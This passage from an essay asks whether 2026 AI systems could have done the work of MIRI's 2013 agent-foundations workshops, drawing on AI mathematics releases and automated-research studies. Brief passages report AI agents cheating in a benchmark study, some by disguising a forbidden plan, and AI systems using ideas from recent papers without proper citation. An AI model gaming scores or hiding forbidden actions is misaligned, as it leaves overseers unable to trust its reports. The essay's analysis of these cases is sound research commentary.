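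Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. Readers have to check the others. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

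Together these make up at least 2.4 percent of the manuscripts, since experts had not had time to read most of the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the majority without Lean proofs. He also asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve.

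The writing made checking harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI slop, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results. Epoch's count of solved Erdős problems is better evidence that many of the results are correct, because Bloom had chosen those problems in advance and OpenAI's release included Lean proofs.

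Three more announcements followed on October 26. OpenAI published a proof that it said implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a unit line segment in every direction. It also published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow any algorithm for a certain logic problem must be. The disproof comes with a Lean proof, and two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are examining it with a colleague. They stressed that their involvement does not certify the result (SMARTmania, *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*).

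The third announcement was of a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically well founded. OpenAI gave it to five physicists, who said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Other mathematicians can't check it until then, just as nobody outside MIRI's circle could check Sawin's proof before December 2014.

### Finding the right theorem

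Christiano came to the pilot suspecting that a fixed-point theorem would help, and Stiennon later supplied a textbook reference for the version the proof needs. A system trained on most of the mathematical literature should be good at finding such theorems and references. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a user wanted to prove new bounds for the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner. The co-mathematician's literature agent found the papers containing the methods used for earlier bounds and looked up the exact theorems. Zheng and colleagues also report that the system found references that researchers had overlooked, but examples like these don't give a success rate.

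Giving AI systems more papers may not help much. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their systems an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but noted that the same collection had made no difference to results in an earlier benchmark. Either the models had already learned the contents of the papers they could use, or they were bad at searching for the others.

A more serious problem is that systems use known ideas without naming their source. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results by a version of Astra, all with complete Lean proofs (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs*, 2026). The company said that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean could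 not have revealed this, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

This would have mattered at the July 2013 workshop, where the participants weren't sure that Sawin's theorem was new. Readers later asked whether Gaifman and Snir had proved it in 1982. An AI system could have compared the two papers quickly, but a system that reproduced an old argument without identifying it as old would have made the question harder to answer.

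### Checking a draft

In December 2013, Fallenstein noticed that the draft on cooperation had not properly shown that the moves of two modal agents depend only on their formulas. An AI system could look for such a gap by reading the draft as a referee would, or by translating it into Lean.

Translating the proof into Lean is the more reliable way to test the theorem, since Lean would not accept the proof with the lemma missing. However, a capable system might prove the lemma itself and continue, as Astra did when it corrected the polynomial's factors. The theorem would then be proved, but the gap would remain in the draft unless the system reported what it had added.

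There is less evidence about AI systems as referees. Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to look for mismatches between the written and Lean versions of one lemma in the Navier–Stokes proof. In under three and a half minutes it found the missing derivative and gave the relevant page and lines of code. But they had told it which lemma to examine, a hint Fallenstein did not have.

*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) gives a mathematician's account of asking GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October release. The model described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. It may have found a real error or raised a false alarm, and an expert will have to decide which. A checker that raises many false alarms would be of little use at a workshop, because the participants would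 spend their week answering them.

None of these cases gives an error rate. Measuring one would require giving a system many drafts, some sound and some with known gaps, and counting the gaps it missed and its false alarms. First Proof's organisers still relied entirely on human referees in their second round. Any checks OpenAI made before its October release missed the sign error that led it to withdraw three manuscripts.

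### A task that never needed AI

By the end of the April 2013 workshop, an ordinary program was already doing one of the participants' tasks. Bárász and Herreshoff's model checker works out how two modal agents will play. If its code is correct, it always gives the right answer, and it takes almost no time for simple agents. A language model that judged the agents by reading them would be less reliable. Even the best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test misjudged some of the programs it read.

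An AI system from late 2026 would be more useful for writing the model checker, which is a short program once somebody has explained the method. It could also use the checker to look for counterexamples, trying small formulas in turn until it found an opponent that exploited a proposed agent or showed that the agent could have done better.

The participants would still have had to describe the output correctly. When a reader asked in June 2013 whether PrudentBots of different strengths cooperate, LaVictoire said that they do and that the program had confirmed it. He had misremembered which case the program covered, though the program itself had made no mistake.

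## AI systems as sources of problems and ideas

Bárász and Herreshoff could write their model checker only because participants in the April 2013 workshop had defined modal agents without being asked to. At every workshop, people also had to choose problems, decide which failed ideas were worth repairing, and notice when a theorem didn't serve its intended purpose. These tasks are harder to test than proving a given statement. In discussing their own problems, First Proof's organisers acknowledged that most research consists of working out what the question is (Anthropic, 2026).

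### Before there was anything to prove

The work on cooperation began with a choice of problem. In December 2011, Slepnev posted a formal model of updateless decision theory that he had developed with Vladimir Nesov, and two months later Stiennon applied it to cooperation in Peano arithmetic. According to MIRI, the success of these posts inspired LaVictoire to try something similar for timeless decision theory. He produced Masquerade, then had to decide whether its flaw was worth repairing and what would count as an optimal program. When the workshop began, sixteen months after Slepnev's post, neither modal agents nor PrudentBot existed yet.

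The last step would have been much easier to automate than the earlier ones. PrudentBot's rule is short, so once the participants had the model checker, a program could probably have found it by trying short formulas in turn, if somebody had specified what to look for.

But deciding what to look for was the difficult part. If the program only has to be unexploitable, DefectBot is perfect. If it must also cooperate with its own copy, FairBot is good enough. PrudentBot is better only if we count FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a fault, and Barasz and colleagues had to argue for that with their story about a cold virus.

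A construction can also meet every formal requirement and still fail to serve its purpose. Herreshoff's list of theories is an example, since machines that use it never press the button. An AI system asked only for a consistent list in which each theory proves the next one sound would have reported success. The essay *Agent foundations* notes more generally that mathematics doesn't require axioms or theorems to reflect anything in reality.

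### Agents with an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research questions without a fixed target. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. An agent worked on each question, and the researchers who had written the original paper then graded its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

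The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web. They did all the engineering themselves, including searching the literature, fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

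The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors' early approaches. But the agents tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped them when the results were negative. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its $3,000.

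The pilot's participants also had a week of failures, but they treated each one as a fault in that version of the idea, while the agents in this experiment treated a failed version as evidence against the whole idea.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send its draft to a second copy of the model, which saw only the paper and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human experts, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. This suggests the model was better at recognising weak research than at improving it. However, both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

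Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in much the same way when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the questions required experiments rather than mathematics.

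### Agents with a score to improve

Agents using the same model did much better when they had something to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave them ten known faults of language models to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). All ten had public benchmarks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed training methods, tested each one by training a small model for about half an hour, and shared the scores with the others. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

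Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

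In a second comparison, which is more relevant to the workshops, the agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. So the agents could choose a direction as well as experienced people, at least when somebody had already defined the problem and how to measure success. Chen and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to open-ended research.

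The choice of measure mattered here too. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't work well beyond it, just as a search that tested only whether programs were unexploitable would have returned DefectBot. Searching for PrudentBot once the model checker existed would have been a task like Chen's, while inventing modal agents was more like working on the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

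In one experiment, a model helped to prepare a more capable successor, the situation that first interested MIRI. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after full training. The workshops had looked for proofs that a successor could be trusted, whereas Sonnet 5 had only test scores for those ten faults.

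### What researchers in the field report

*what comes with cheap math* is a first-hand account of using AI on a problem close to those the workshops worked on. The post's author and Anson Berns study when one logical inductor can trust another, as a model of when people can justifiably trust AI. Over two months, they developed the mathematics mostly with Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to verify everything in Lean.

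The researcher felt that the model had passed "some sort of tipping point" and that they could now keep making progress with it, but they couldn't say with confidence that this was faster than working without AI. They didn't read the Lean code. Instead, they asked the model whether the code proved what the written version claimed, and several times this revealed large gaps. Going through the results slowly enough to understand them had already taken a couple of weeks, and a rough draft would take at least two more. The post calls this backlog "intellectual debt". It also warns that one can get a proof past Lean by adding assumptions, and that Lean can't check whether a model of the world is a good one.

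Another researcher was less impressed. This researcher wrote in the online discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* that a colleague tried to give a language model a task about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and writing code, and they occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new, they were "almost always useless" because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. Someone in the same discussion was still testing Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had so far found that they improved on earlier models at things those models already did fairly well.

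The two researchers may disagree because their tasks differ. Much of the work on trust between inductors was translating existing results about when to defer to somebody else's judgment into logical induction, a published framework. The second researcher was describing attempts to get new theory from the models. If that explains the disagreement, an AI system would have been more useful in December 2013, when the participants were extending existing constructions, than when LaVictoire was looking for a way to formalize timeless decision theory.

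In 2025, Demski asked whether anyone could confirm a case of a language model producing a new insight that helped a scientific or mathematical project. He was responding to Cole Wyeth, who had predicted that language models couldn't do novel research. Mathematical results from 2026 contradict that prediction, although most answered questions people had already asked. Researchers now also use AI to develop new theory. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) defines new equilibria for people who end up working against their future selves, and describes its mathematics as developed "with substantial AI assistance".

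Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes a system that the organisation built to speed up its own alignment research. The system didn't make the researchers more productive, but it was useful for collecting examples of how automated research goes wrong.

Mathematicians in other fields also report that AI helps them, but mostly not with the central ideas. In *LLMs in math 2026*, Pixton (2026) thought this was the first year in which language models had helped his understanding of mathematics more than they harmed it, though the effect was still small. A reader of *what comes with cheap math* quoted an interview in which Terence Tao estimated that the papers he now writes would take five times as long without AI, mainly because they contain more code, pictures and references. He still does the hardest part with pen and paper.

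These are a few people's impressions, mostly of models that have since been replaced. None of these people compared the same work done with and without AI.

### Many cheap copies

An AI system can try far more ideas than a good participant, even if it is worse at having them. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the processors. At that price, somebody could repeat the pilot's week hundreds of times, using each run to test different versions of the reflection principle against the liar sentence. They could also rerun a whole workshop twenty times, which is impossible with people, to see which results were easy to find and which depended on luck.

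Each copy would also have broader knowledge than any participant had. MIRI had to bring together people who knew provability logic, game theory and programming, whereas one model has learned about all three. Copies can learn from each other as well. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared their results on sycophancy, the agents' improvement fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent of what was possible. That comparison used only one run with the forum and one without, so the difference could be chance.

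Low prices can also mislead. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't report how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

The main difficulty is that copies of the same model tend to produce similar ideas. Chen and colleagues found that 98 percent of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy used the same basic technique, as did 95 percent of those for power-seeking. The agents had followed the dominant approach in the literature. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, they had 6,749 scientists judge ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow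 "hivemind" of similar ideas.

A coincidence in cryptography may have the same cause. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on the same problem in different ways. They submitted their papers three hours apart. We would expect this if the model had supplied most of the answer, but the researchers may simply have tried the problem as soon as a model could solve it.

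Similar ideas do little harm when agents have a score to aim for. Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely the agents explored and how well they did, and on some faults the agents switched techniques when another worked better. Two more agents had to propose methods that an AI judge considered novel, and these methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations, however, the new method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

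At a workshop, there was often no score to show that everyone was on the wrong track. Ten copies of a system that found Demski's proposal attractive might all have missed the fault that Sawin noticed. But the reviewer in Kirgis's experiment was a copy of the model that wrote the papers, and it still found many of their faults. People share blind spots too. The four participants in the pilot and nearly all their readers missed the misprint in the main theorem. None of these studies measured whether copies of a model overlook the same errors more often than a group of people does, which is the important question.

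Errors are most dangerous when both people and agents miss them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could contain such errors even if no AI system sabotages it. Much of this research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so it could produce a convincing but wrong case that a new system is safe. This argument fits the workshops' hardest tasks, though it does not rest on measurements. Lean can check a proof about a definition, but nobody has a comparable test of whether the definition is the right one.

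More attempts also give people more to check. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of their 1,601 trials. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in some it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. They could catch this by reading the agents' code and reasoning, but the equivalent at a workshop would be a plausible definition with a flaw that takes an expert days to find. Experts' time might then limit progress more than the supply of ideas does.

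Replacing the workshop participants with AI would also deprive them of training. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, describe AI tools that can write rigorous proofs from a rough sketch. They worry that doctoral students who use these tools may not learn which approaches are promising and which questions are interesting, because students develop that judgment by spending years on technical details. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked this kind of judgment, so people may stop learning it before AI systems can supply it. An all-AI workshop in May 2015 might have produced better posts than the real one, but it would not have brought Garrabrant and Eisenstat to MIRI.

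### A replay of April 2013

Rerunning the April 2013 workshop could settle some of these questions. Each group would receive only what the participants could have known on April 1, two days before the workshop began, including textbooks on provability logic, the draft on truth and probability, LaVictoire's posts about Masquerade and Demski's paper on his prior. The material should also include ideas that later led nowhere, because providing only Masquerade and Löb's theorem would lead the groups straight to modal agents. The instructions should be as loose as the originals, with several open problems and no list of theorems to prove.

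The organisers would compare groups of people, groups of AI systems, and mixed groups. They would assign the people at random, give every group the same number of days, and record what each group spent. They would need several groups of each kind because the real workshops varied so much in what they produced. All-AI groups are cheap to repeat, and the organisers could make the human groups affordable by using teams of four for a week, as in the pilot.

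The judges shouldn't know which kind of group produced each piece of work, so an editor would first put everything into the same format and style. The judges would then score the choice of problem, the definitions and the proofs separately, so that a group couldn't make up for a pointless question with a correct theorem. They would also record how long they took to find each error. This kind of judging is unreliable when rushed. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Each piece of work would therefore need several judges with days to spend on it. A year later, the organisers could check which results other researchers had used, and whether the people in the mixed groups had learned as much as those who worked without AI.

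The simple version of this test wouldn't work with today's models, because the draft on cooperation has been online and discussed since June 2013. A model that proposed PrudentBot might be repeating its training data. Turning off web access or telling the model to ignore later work wouldn't remove what it learned in training. Asking it beforehand whether it recognises PrudentBot would catch only the obvious cases, since training might also have biased it towards the approaches that succeeded. Human participants who knew the field would pose the same problem, so the organisers would have to find capable mathematicians who had never read these papers.

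In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck tried something a little like a replay when he tested whether GPT-5 could reproduce the main theorem of a recent paper on convex optimization. He describes the test in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). He chose the problem because he already knew of a result worth finding, but the participants in April 2013 didn't know whether there was one to find.

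One remedy is to use fresh problems, as Kirgis and colleagues did. A group now working on the theory of agents could save a copy of its notes on a certain date, before publishing anything, and let the other groups start from that copy. The notes would have to stay private until the test was over. The chats and summaries that accompany *what comes with cheap math* would have made a good starting point, but they are now public, so future models may train on them. First Proof's problems were fresh too, but they came with precise statements. In a replay, the groups would have to write the statements themselves.

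The other remedy is to train a model only on text written before April 2013. This would test directly whether an AI system could have made the workshop's discoveries. The builders would need to remove later edits and comments from old web pages, and keep problems from later papers out of any further training in reasoning. The model would have much less text to learn from than today's systems, so it would probably be weaker. If it came up with modal agents anyway, that would be strong evidence that the discovery didn't need the people who made it. If it failed, the cause might only be the smaller amount of training text, and we would learn little about what a leading system of 2026 could do.
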